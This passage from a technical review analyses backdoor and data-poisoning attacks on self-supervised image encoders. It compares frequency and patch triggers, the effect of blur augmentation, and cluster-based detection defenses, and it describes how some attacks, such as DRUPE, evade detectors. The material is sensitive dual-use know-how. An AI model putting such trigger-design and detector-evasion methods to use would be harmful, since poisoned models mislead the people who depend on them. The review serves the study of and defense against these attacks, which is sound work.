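| ImageNet-100, CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100, patch at random positions | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100, patch in the corner | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
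| ImageNet-100, clean encoder | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues include test images that already belong to the target class in their success rates. Even an accurate classifier unaffected by the trigger would therefore score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100, and the corner patch did no better.

The corner patch failed with all three methods, even though it was on the right class and at the same poisoning rate as the others. This is good evidence that cropping can defeat a patch. Testing a patch fixed in the centre would have separated the effect of cropping from that of always using the same position.

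CTRL was weaker on ImageNet-100, whose images Li and colleagues shrank to 64×64 pixels, but its success rates were still at least 12 times those of clean encoders. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, CTRL's success rates ranged from 42.3% to 83.9%.

The comparison with the patch somewhat favours CTRL, because the main tests used a trigger twice as strong at test time as in training. When Li and colleagues varied only the strength at test time, success against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 rose from 36% at the training strength to 99% at five times that strength. (Another of their experiments gives 67% at what seems to be the same training strength, so the results may vary a lot between runs.)

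The attacker can hide a weak trigger in the training data and use a stronger one later, so a low success rate with a weak trigger doesn't show that the encoder failed to learn it. Li and colleagues explain the attack by entanglement, in which matching views that contain both the trigger and the target class brings the features of the two together.

### The effect of blur

Li and colleagues used cropping, flipping, colour distortion and greyscale, and say they followed earlier work in this. They did not use blur, although Huang and colleagues did. The omission matters a great deal for CTRL, because blur weakens short waves most. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a wave of wavelength $\lambda$ by

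$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is one pixel and the crop has not been enlarged, at most about 34% of CTRL's longer wave remains, and about 1% of its shorter one.

Two other groups tested CTRL with and without blur: Chen, Gui and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and Sun and colleagues on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam.

| Data set and study | Blur | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
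| CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues | No | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues | No | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Chen, Gui and colleagues | No | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Chen, Gui and colleagues | Yes | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues | No | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues | Yes | – | – | 1.0% |
| ImageNet-100, Chen, Gui and colleagues | Yes | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

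The best support for the claim that augmentation destroys triggers comes from two groups, which independently found that blur, a common augmentation, turned CTRL from a strong attack into a weak or useless one. Both groups were proposing rival attacks, so they had an interest in CTRL doing badly, but Chen, Gui and colleagues got results close to the original ones when they left blur out.

However, the same blur doesn't stop a larger patch. In the ImageNet-100 tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues, the randomly placed patch succeeded 34% to 70% of the time, while CTRL succeeded less than 5% of the time. Without blur, CTRL had beaten the patch in all the original tests. Which trigger survives depends on the user's choice of augmentations, which the attacker may not know in advance.

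Sun and colleagues also got much lower rates than the original study on CIFAR-10 without blur. They attribute this to their better training setup, which gave about 90% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 80% in the original. But their ImageNet-100 encoders were also much more accurate than the original ones, and CTRL worked better on those with SimCLR and BYOL than it had in the original study, so better training doesn't always protect against the attack.

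Adding blur raised accuracy on clean images by two or three percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues, but lowered it by about the same amount in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test. Li and colleagues found that CTRL remained effective when they added random noise of up to 16/255 of the pixel range. Noise of 25/255 reduced its success rate to 16%, but also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

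Weaker augmentation helps the defender against attacks that use cropping to link the trigger with the target. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that allowing only crops that cover at least 80% of the image reduced the success rate of Noisy Alignment from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%.

### The size and position of a patch

Huang and colleagues tested their defense against BadNets squares of different sizes and in different places. Without the defense, every version succeeded more than 92% of the time. With it, the success rates were:

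| Position | Attack success | Size | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1.27% | 1×1 | 0.80% |
| Upper right | 0.53% | 2×2 | 0.65% |
| Centre | 0.51% | 3×3 | 1.27% |
| Lower left | 0.64% | 4×4 | 1.02% |
| Lower right | 1.41% | – | – |

A square in the centre should survive most crops, so if the defense worked mainly because cropping damaged the trigger, the attack should have been most successful there. It was no more successful there than in the corners. The better explanation is that the squares were spread over many classes.

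The size tests are less useful. The 3×3 results are identical to those for the upper left corner, so Huang and colleagues apparently ran all the size tests there, where cropping often removes the patch. Even the largest square covered only 1.6% of the image. Studies that found working backdoors generally used larger patches, as the next table shows. The table's results for Huang and colleagues come from a frozen encoder with a head trained on all the given labels, before any filtering.

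| Study and data set | Patch | Share of image | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2×2 | 0.4% | Many classes | 5% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 2×2 | 0.4% | Target class | 2.5% | 5–6% |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5×5 | 2.4% | Target class | 1% | 33–53% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8×8 | 6.3% | Target class | 5% | 40–69% |
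| Saha and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 50×50 | 5.0% | Target class | 0.5% | 9–29% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 50×50 | 5.0% | Target class | 0.5% | 34–70% |

Among the attacks on one class, only the one with the smallest patch failed, and that patch had about a sixth of the area of the next smallest. This fits the earlier suggestion that the label-consistent attack failed because its trigger was too small. But the attacks also differed in blur, position and adversarial perturbation, so the table can't establish a minimum size. If the square was always in a corner, cropping alone might have stopped the attack.

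A larger patch doesn't help when it is spread over many classes. Huang and colleagues tested BadNets on ImageNet with a 32×32-pixel Apple logo, which covers about 2% of the image. The attack succeeded only 0.26% of the time after the full defense.

More recent work also relies on patches that survive augmentation. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked models that learn features and sort images into groups in the same training run, without labels. They recommend a localised patch that remains stable under cropping, resizing, flipping and colour changes, and they place it at random.

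In tests with several classes, Zhou and colleagues gave each class its own patch during training, then put one class's patch on images of another at test time. This substantially disrupted the grouping, though the amount varied across data sets. The patches barely affected a clean model, whose accuracy fell from 89.5% to 89.0% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so the disruption came mostly from what the model trained on patched images had learned. The experiment also supports the idea that class spread matters, because each patch was concentrated on one class even though the model never saw the class names.

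### Why the defense stops whole-image triggers

The Blended and WaNet attacks use triggers that cover the whole image, yet both had success rates below 2% on CIFAR-10 against Huang and colleagues' defense. This suggests that cropping is not the only obstacle.

Both attacks probably fail mainly because, like BadNets, they spread the trigger over many classes. To test this, one could add the Blended picture only to images of the target class and leave their labels correct. If the attack then worked, the spread over classes would explain the earlier failure, but if it still failed, augmentation would be the more likely explanation.

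Some evidence suggests that the encoder kept a trace of these triggers. Before filtering, with an ordinary loss for the head, attack success was 12.2% for Blended and 9.5% for WaNet, but 5.2% for BadNets. All three attacks gave the same number of images the false label "cat", so a general bias towards cats should have affected them about equally. The head may therefore have used a little information in the features about the whole-image triggers, Blended and WaNet. With a loss less sensitive to false labels, their rates fell to 6.2% and 7.1%, while BadNets stayed at 5.1%.

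The Blended attack almost always succeeded in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, which also suggests that its trigger image can survive augmentation. But the model could have learned the backdoor in the later stages of the defense rather than during pretraining.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness that WaNet may have. If the trigger is itself one of the augmentations, the encoder learns to ignore it. For example, if the trigger turns an image grey, an encoder that matches grey and coloured views perfectly will give a grey truck the same features as a coloured one.

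Zhang, Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let $F$ be an encoder and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of augmentations used in training. They call the encoder perfectly trained if, for every image $x$ and every two augmentations $A_1$ and $A_2$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$s\big(F(A_1(x)),\, F(A_2(x))\big) = 1$$

where $s$ measures similarity. If the trigger function is in $\mathcal{A}$, nobody can plant a backdoor with it in such an encoder. This follows almost directly from the definition, and no real encoder is perfect. Warping isn't one of SimCLR's augmentations either, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover WaNet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that real encoders also learn to ignore small changes that resemble the augmentations.

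They report that a model based on a SimCLR encoder performed poorly at distinguishing WaNet images from augmented ones, and that the two kinds overlapped in a t-SNE plot. In a more useful experiment, the attacker retrains the encoder with BadEncoder, moving triggered images directly towards the target class. Class spread is no obstacle there because the attacker links the trigger to the class directly. WaNet still succeeded only 10.9% of the time on average across six pairs of data sets, while a visible patch with a related method averaged 96.9%. WaNet therefore seems to have a problem separate from class spread, but Blended, which adds a fixed picture, may not share it.

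### Triggers optimised to survive

An attacker can also search for a trigger that the augmentations don't remove. INACTIVE, an attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, trains a network to make subtle colour changes that differ as much as possible from those made by augmentation. Across the same six pairs of data sets, it succeeded 99.1% of the time on average. But the attacker knows the augmentations and retrains the encoder, so the result is poor evidence about what an encoder would learn from poisoned data alone.

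In Sun and colleagues' bi-level trigger optimisation, the attacker needs to control only a small part of the data. The attacker repeatedly trains a substitute encoder with augmentation on poisoned images and adjusts the trigger so that triggered images stay close to the target class. The victim trains a separate encoder, using a method the attacker need not know. The trigger varies from image to image and changes no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range.

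At a poisoning rate of 1%, this attack succeeded 84.6% to 94.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. Blur did not weaken it. With SimSiam on ImageNet-100, success was 98.6% without blur and 99.1% with it, while blur reduced CTRL's success to chance. Sun and colleagues included blur when they optimised the trigger, which probably helped it survive.

Simulating the victim's training was important too. When Sun and colleagues left that step out and optimised only the trigger, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% with SimCLR and 17.4% with SimSiam.

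These high rates overstate how much the victim's encoder learns from the poisoned images. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that the optimised triggers succeed 80% to 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 without any poisoning, because an encoder already represents them much like the target class. By their figures, poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points. Sun and colleagues report a much lower rate, about 10%, for encoders without a backdoor, but it is unclear whether they measured this with the optimised trigger.

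The effect of poisoning was larger on ImageNet-100. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured success rates of 31.6% to 77.6%. After they subtracted the rate for a clean encoder, 23 to 47 points remained. That difference is the better evidence that an encoder can learn a trigger despite strong augmentation.

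## Whether triggered images form their own cluster or merge with the target class

An encoder that learns a trigger may place triggered images in their own cluster or among images of the target class. Li and colleagues argue that if "cat" is the target class, a truck image with the trigger merges with clean cat images, which makes the triggered image hard to detect. Tejankar and colleagues, however, find poisoned images by clustering features, which should work only if the trigger draws images together. Both can be right, because a tight group of triggered images can lie inside the much looser group of cat images.

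### Why matching views could merge the trigger with the class

In the paper that introduced the CTRL attack, Li and colleagues explain merging with a simple model. Let $x$ be a clean cat, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the cat with the trigger. The model assumes that the encoder mixes their features linearly, which is only approximately true of real encoders:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

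The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mixture. The similarity of two triggered views of the same image is then a sum of three terms:

$$(1-\alpha)^2\, s_{\text{clean}} + \alpha^2\, s_{\text{trigger}} + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{cross}}$$

Each $s$ is a dot product of features. The clean term compares the cat in one view with the cat in the other, and the trigger term does the same for the trigger. The cross term compares the cat in one view with the trigger in the other, averaged over the two ways of doing so. Training raises the total, and it can do so by giving the cat and the trigger similar features. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the cross term has half the weight.

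To get a bound, Li and colleagues add two assumptions about a well-trained encoder whose features all have length 1. Alignment means that two views of an image have a similarity of at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, and that augmentation does not change the trigger's features. Uniformity means that the encoder spreads images evenly over a sphere, so two different images have a similarity of about zero on average. The products in the clean and trigger terms are at most 1, so the cross term has to make up the rest:

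$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, f(x)^\top f(r) \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon) - (1-\alpha)^2 - \alpha^2 \;=\; 2\alpha(1-\alpha) - \varepsilon$$

Dividing by $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

$$f(x)^\top f(r) \geq 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to a truck $\tilde{x}$. Its similarity to a clean cat is $(1-\alpha)f(\tilde{x})^\top f(x) + \alpha f(r)^\top f(x)$. By uniformity, the truck's own part averages zero, which leaves

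$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)\right] \geq \alpha - \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at $\alpha = 0.1$, peaks at 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$ and drops to −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Li and colleagues use the drop at high $\alpha$ to explain why a trigger can be too strong. But the similarity itself need not fall when its lower bound does.

A more serious problem is that the proof's measure of alignment depends on the mixture's length. Suppose the cat's features and the trigger's are at right angles and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mixture then has a length of only 0.71, so even two identical views have a dot product of 0.5. In the proof, this counts as poor alignment, which can only be improved by moving the trigger's features towards the cat's. But SimCLR uses cosine similarity, which divides by length, so these two views would already match perfectly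 and training would have no such reason to merge the features. The bound therefore makes merging plausible, but measurements are needed to show whether it happens.

### How triggered images move as the trigger gets stronger

The CTRL paper measures merging with an entanglement ratio that starts from the triggered images. Li and colleagues took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and made ten augmented views of each, a pool of 80,000 views. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all classes, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each in the pool, and counted how many belonged to the target class $t$:

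$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{1000 \cdot 100}\sum_{x_*}\;\sum_{x^+ \in \mathcal{N}_{100}(x_*)} \mathbb{1}\left[c(x^+) = t\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_{100}(x_*)$ is the set of neighbours and $c(x^+)$ is a neighbour's class. As the trigger grew stronger in both training and test images, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell to 0. Attack success also rose and fell, but lagged behind the ratio, probably because a classifier head can still assign the target label to images that have moved some distance from the target class. In a supervised attack, success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

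A ratio of 100% is strong evidence that the trigger moves images of every class towards the target class. It does not show that triggered images merge with the target class, because the pool they are compared against contains only clean images. Triggered images of trucks that formed their own cluster would also give a ratio of 100% if the target class were the clean class nearest to that cluster.

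The later study's version of the ratio is better for testing whether triggered images merge with the target class, because it counts poisoned images among the neighbours of clean ones. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of a clean target-class image's neighbours were poisoned, and about the same share were clean images of its own class. The poisoned images in this attack belong to the target class, which would raise the ratio anyway. But the poisoned images also belonged to the target class in most of the supervised attacks, and in those attacks they made up no larger a share of the neighbours than images from an unrelated class.

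Li and colleagues also estimated how much information a triggered image's features share with those of its clean version. In a supervised network, this overlap quickly dropped to a minimum as the trigger got stronger, while attack success stayed near 100%. In contrastive encoders it dropped gradually, and the attack worked best while the features still reflected some of the original image. This supports the idea that a contrastive encoder needs the poisoned images' ordinary content to connect the trigger with the target class.

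The connection seems to form gradually through the network. When Li and colleagues cut a SimCLR encoder off at four successively later points and trained a head on each shortened version, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.1%, 79.3% and 83.1%, and attack success rose from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%.

### Training losses and detectors

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images often falls to nearly zero within a few epochs because the trigger is easy to learn. Li and colleagues found that in contrastive training, the losses on poisoned and clean images fell at similar rates, though poisoned images had slightly lower loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

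This weakens defenses such as anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside the images whose loss drops fastest. When it set aside 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in the supervised attack but only 2.4% in the contrastive one. In the contrastive attack, setting aside 5% of the images caught 39.6% of the poisoned ones, and setting aside 10% caught 56.0%, far more than the 5% and 10% that random selection would catch.

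The backdoor also tends to develop alongside the ordinary features. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet-100 encoder during training, with laptops as the target class. False positives rose from 114 after 20 epochs to 416 after 40 and 2,390 after 60, while accuracy on clean images rose from 24% to 52%. False positives rose more slowly when geese were the target.

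Another detector, SCAn, splits an image's features into a part that is typical of its class and a part that varies. It then looks for a class that seems to be a mixture of two groups. Li and colleagues tested it on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and their later study added results for a contrastive patch attack. The table shows the share of triggered images that SCAn found at three false-positive rates.

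| Training and trigger | 0.5% false positives | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, frequency trigger (CTRL) | 28.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Supervised, frequency trigger | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Contrastive, patch (later study) | 28.4% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Supervised, patch (later study) | 51.5% | 71.8% | 85.5% |
| Supervised, patch (CTRL paper) | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Comparing 28% for CTRL with 97% for the supervised patch is misleading because both the trigger and the kind of training differ. With the same frequency trigger, the figures are 28% for contrastive training and 63% for supervised training. With a patch, the difference is only about nine percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. Contrastive training makes triggered images harder to find, but the type of trigger also matters.

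Pruning the neurons that respond least to clean images stopped the supervised attack with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but in the contrastive encoder, attack success and accuracy fell together. A different pruning method, which removes the channels most able to amplify a change in their input, cut contrastive attack success to 14.3% and left accuracy at 80.4%. At least some of the encoder's response to the trigger could therefore be separated from its ordinary features.

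### A dense group near the target class

The best evidence that triggered images form a group of their own also comes from Li and colleagues. They measured the average distance between images in each group, using a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. On a normalised scale, triggered images scored 0.0 and every clean class scored at least 0.56. (The zero presumably marks the bottom of the scale, not identical features.)

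A dense group like this can still overlap with the target class. Suppose the average distance is 0.6 between clean cats, 0.2 between triggered images, and 0.45 between a clean cat and a triggered image. These figures are invented, but a small, tight group at the centre of a large round one would give roughly these distances in many dimensions. A typical triggered image would have a silhouette score of 0.56, which suggests a fairly distinct cluster, while a typical clean cat would score −0.25, which suggests overlap. A clean cat would have many triggered neighbours, but a search for dense groups would still find the triggered images.

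Li and colleagues used the DBSCAN algorithm to look for groups with at least a chosen number of images close together. They removed the images it flagged and trained a new SimCLR encoder on the rest.

| Poisoning rate | Minimum group size | Poisoned images found | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
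| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The OPTICS algorithm found 99.6% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate without removing any clean ones. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

The OPTICS result rules out complete merging, at least for this attack. The poisoned images belonged to the target class, so a method that could only recognise the class would also have removed thousands of clean images. The encoder must have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones because of the trigger.

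Tests on other data sets suggest that the dense cluster lies near the target class. Li and colleagues trained encoders with trucks as the target class, then trained heads on data without that class. The heads tended to classify triggered images as buses, pickup trucks or trains. In the later study, most triggered images ended up in a single wrong class, as expected if they form a dense cluster.

### Finding poisoned images through clusters

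PatchSearch, a defense by Tejankar and colleagues, takes an encoder trained on the poisoned data and uses k-means to sort the training images into 1,000 clusters. For a sample of images in each cluster, it finds the 60×60-pixel region that contributes most to the cluster assignment, pastes that region onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many move to that region's cluster. A real trigger should move many of them. PatchSearch repeatedly drops the clusters with the lowest counts and samples the rest again. It then uses the 20 most suspicious regions to train a small classifier, which searches the whole data set for the trigger.

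PoisonCAM, the defense of Qian and colleagues, differs mainly in how it locates the trigger. It covers random parts of an image with 256 different masks and checks which ones move the image to another cluster or away from its cluster's centre.

The table shows results averaged over ten target classes on ImageNet-100, using the square patches from Saha and colleagues. MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo, and here it uses a larger network, a vision transformer.

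| Defense | Encoder | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Share of removed images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | BYOL | 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| PatchSearch | MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| PatchSearch | MoCo v3 | 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% |
| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 84.4% | 5.4% |
| PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | MoCo v3 | 1% | 99.0% | 20.9% |
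| PoisonCAM | MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 98.7% | 49.3% |
| PoisonCAM | MoCo v3 | 1% | 99.1% | 64.3% |

PoisonCAM looks far better than the rerun of PatchSearch, but hardly better than the original PatchSearch results. The rerun did especially badly for laptops and pirate ships, where attack success after retraining on the cleaned data was still 24.5% and 15.1%, compared with 2.4% and 0.2% with PoisonCAM.

These detection rates overstate how well the clusters separate poisoned images, because the final classifier detects the patch from the pixels. A better measure is the share of poisoned images among the 20 most suspicious. This averaged 99.5% with BYOL, and it was 96.5% with MoCo v3 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. It was only 52.5% with MoCo v2, on which the attack was much weaker, so Tejankar and colleagues had to clean the data with a MoCo v3 encoder instead. Their search therefore works best when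 the encoder has learned the trigger well.

On CIFAR-10, PatchSearch did not need its final classifier, because removing the most suspicious 10% of clusters removed every poisoned image. This result would be possible even if poisoned and clean airplanes shared clusters, because airplanes, the target class, make up 10% of the dataset. PatchSearch detects that pasting the trigger onto other images moves them into the suspicious clusters, which could happen whether or not triggered images have a cluster to themselves.

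PoisonCAM may be better evidence for separation. If covering the trigger square on a poisoned Rottweiler image moves the image to a different cluster, the square must have set it apart from otherwise similar Rottweilers. However, with 1,000 clusters for 100 classes, the image may only have moved from one group of Rottweilers to another. The method also uses distances to the cluster's centre, so it can succeed even if the image stays in the same cluster.

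### Density as a sign of poisoning during training

In *DIFT* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues look for unusually dense features while the encoder is still training. They find the images whose $k$th nearest neighbour is closest, then measure each one's distance from ten known clean images from each class. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the dense poisoned images were farther from their nearest class than the dense clean images were.

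This is evidence against complete merging, since even the target class was not especially close. But dense clean images probably lie near the middle of their classes, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoned images are farther out than ordinary clean images. Zhu and colleagues also used CTRL at twice the original attack's default training strength, which may have pushed the poisoned images farther from their class.

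The defense then trains the encoder to spread the suspected images apart and continues training on the remaining data. Attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.0% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and from 49.1% to 5.3% on ImageNet-100. Without the spreading step, attack success on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%. The density of the suspected images therefore seems closely tied to this backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the density, but it is not convincing. They assume that adding the trigger, an operation $A$, shrinks the distance between any two images $z$ and $z'$ by at least a factor $C$:

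$$C\,\lVert A(z) - A(z')\rVert \leq \lVert z - z'\rVert$$

They then derive an upper bound on the distance between features that shrinks as $C$ and the poisoning rate grow. But CTRL adds almost the same pattern to every image, which leaves their differences almost unchanged, so $C$ is about 1. A 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image typically raises $C$ only to about 1.01. When $C$ is exactly 1, the bound does not depend on the poisoning rate. To cover triggered images specifically, they also assume what needs to be explained, that the trigger brings features closer together.

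### Encoders that the attacker trains

Some of the most striking reports of separate clusters involve attackers who tamper with the encoder directly rather than poison its pretraining data. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder, triggered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to each other, compared with 0.27 for clean images. The distance between the triggered and clean distributions was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two random sets of clean images (0.0075).

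This follows largely from BadEncoder's design, in which the attacker trains the encoder to pull all triggered images towards a few reference images. Tao and colleagues did not test CTRL or the attacks of Saha and colleagues, in which the attacker controls only some of the training images, so their measurements give little evidence of where an ordinary contrastive loss would place triggered images. *DEFUSE* (2026) also distinguishes data poisoning from attacks that control the training.

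An attacker who controls the training loss can also avoid making a tight cluster. Tao and colleagues' attack, DRUPE, adds loss terms that spread triggered images out and move them closer to the clean data. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a head for traffic signs, the similarity between triggered images fell to 0.34, while attack success was still 97.2%. One detector, Beatrix, was 97% accurate against BadEncoder but only 52% accurate against DRUPE, about the same as guessing. A backdoor therefore doesn't need a dense cluster, but an attacker who can only poison data can't add such terms directly.

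### Whether trigger type and strength explain the difference

The type of trigger explains only part of the disagreement. PatchSearch and PoisonCAM look for patches and would probably miss a frequency trigger that covers the whole image, and SCAn found CTRL's trigger harder to detect than a patch. But Li and colleagues found overlap with both types of trigger, and their dense cluster appeared with the frequency trigger. Much of the disagreement is better explained by a difference in measurement, since some studies measure which class is nearest to the triggered images and others measure how tightly those images are packed.

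Trigger strength matters more because it can change where the images are in feature space. Li and colleagues varied the size of a randomly placed patch, apparently on CIFAR-10, and measured attack success.

| Patch size | Share of a 32×32 image | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10×10 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
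| 15×15 | 22.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20×20 | 39.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If these rates include test images of the target class, as the CTRL paper's rates do, a rate of 0.0% means that the classifier mislabeled even those images when they carried a large patch. This is consistent with triggered images forming a group separate from the target class, though the patch may also have hidden much of the picture.

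Larger patches don't always have this effect. With BYOL on ImageNet-100 and Rottweiler as the target, Tejankar and colleagues got an attack success rate of 39% with a 50×50 patch, 32% with a 75×75 patch and about 50% with a 100×100 patch, which covers 20% of the image. With MoCo v3, the success rate was 40% when each poisoned image had five copies of the usual patch, covering about 25% of it, and 35% when it had one. The share of the image that a trigger covers is therefore not enough to predict when it will be too strong to merge with the target class.

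## Whether other self-supervised objectives behave the same way

Most of the encoders discussed so far learn by matching two views of an image. Saha and colleagues think their attack works because of this matching, and they expected methods without it to resist the attack.

*How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* makes a more general argument. It treats the trigger as a new feature $S$, equal to 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. The attacker should choose the images that maximise the information $S$ shares with the image $X$:

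$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The paper traces both contrastive learning and masked autoencoding to the aim of preserving information about the input, so the argument should apply to both. But the image determines $S$, so the shared information is $H(S)$, which depends only on the poisoning rate. The formula therefore can't explain why similar images work better, since its value is the same whether the poisoned images are all Rottweilers or a random mixture. The paper's experiments don't settle whether other objectives behave the same way either, because SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and Barlow Twins all match views.

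### Puzzles and rotations

Saha and colleagues also tried their attack on two older methods. Jigsaw shuffles the pieces of an image and trains a network to predict their arrangement. RotNet rotates the image and trains a network to predict the angle. They used the same classes, squares and poisoning rate (0.5%) as before.

| Method | Labels used for the head | Accuracy on clean images, poisoned encoder | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Accuracy on triggered images, clean encoder | Accuracy on triggered images, poisoned encoder |
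|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 1% | 20.2% | 47.4 | 57.6 | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| RotNet | 1% | 20.3% | 48.8 | 62.8 | 17.4% | 13.7% |
| Jigsaw | 10% | 35.1% | 48.0 | 45.5 | 31.2% | 30.5% |
| RotNet | 10% | 40.6% | 35.4 | 31.5 | 34.6% | 26.6% |

The false positives barely rose, and even Jigsaw's small rise is doubtful because, with 1% of the labels, the clean averages again seem to cover only five of the ten classes. Over all ten, Jigsaw's clean average is 60.7, slightly above the poisoned one, and RotNet's is 51.9.

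RotNet did learn something about the square, however. With 10% of the labels, poisoning lowered its accuracy on triggered images by 8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for MoCo v2. This is probably because rotating a poisoned image also rotates the square, whose coloured pattern then reveals the angle. But the angle is unrelated to the class, so learning to predict it does little to link the square with Rottweilers. The square is less useful in Jigsaw because its random position gives little information about where a piece belongs.

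Jigsaw and RotNet produce much poorer features, which seriously weakens the comparison. An encoder that can hardly recognise Rottweilers can't easily link a trigger to them. Two view-matching encoders from earlier experiments also had few false positives early in training, when their accuracy was nearly as low, but both later had thousands.

RotNet reached 40.6% accuracy with more labels, but this only partly addresses the objection, since the extra labels improved the head and not the encoder. Saha and colleagues also took the Jigsaw and RotNet features from intermediate layers. Li and colleagues found that truncating a contrastive encoder weakens the attack, so the choice of layer may have contributed to the low counts.

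### Rebuilding hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) has accurate features without matching views. It divides a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and hides 75% of them. The encoder receives the other 49, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's features to rebuild the hidden pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

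Here $x_i$ is the true content of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is the decoder's prediction. The encoder has to keep any information that helps with this prediction, such as colours, textures and the kind of object in the picture.

A 50×50 trigger usually touches 16 patches, about four of which remain visible. An encoder that recognises the visible part can help the decoder fill in the rest, so the loss rewards learning what the trigger looks like. The trigger's link to the class is less useful, because the visible parts of the dog usually suggest that the hidden patches contain a Rottweiler more strongly than the trigger does. Neglecting the truck in a triggered picture of a truck also would not lower the loss, because the decoder has to rebuild the truck.

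In the test by Saha and colleagues, false positives rose from 13 with a clean MAE to 82 (1.7% of the 4,950 images) with a poisoned one. The highest count was 291, for gas mask. Accuracy on triggered images was about 55% for both encoders.

The attack had a much weaker effect on MAE than on MoCo v2, BYOL or MSF, but Saha and colleagues trained the classifier differently. A linear head on frozen MAE features performed badly with 1% of the labels, so they fine-tuned the whole network on those clean labeled images, which may have removed part of the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues also fine-tuned a poisoned MAE and counted 97.6 false positives with 1% of the labels and 40.1 with 10%. More labels had made the attack stronger with frozen view-matching encoders, so this drop suggests that fine-tuning removes some of the backdoor.

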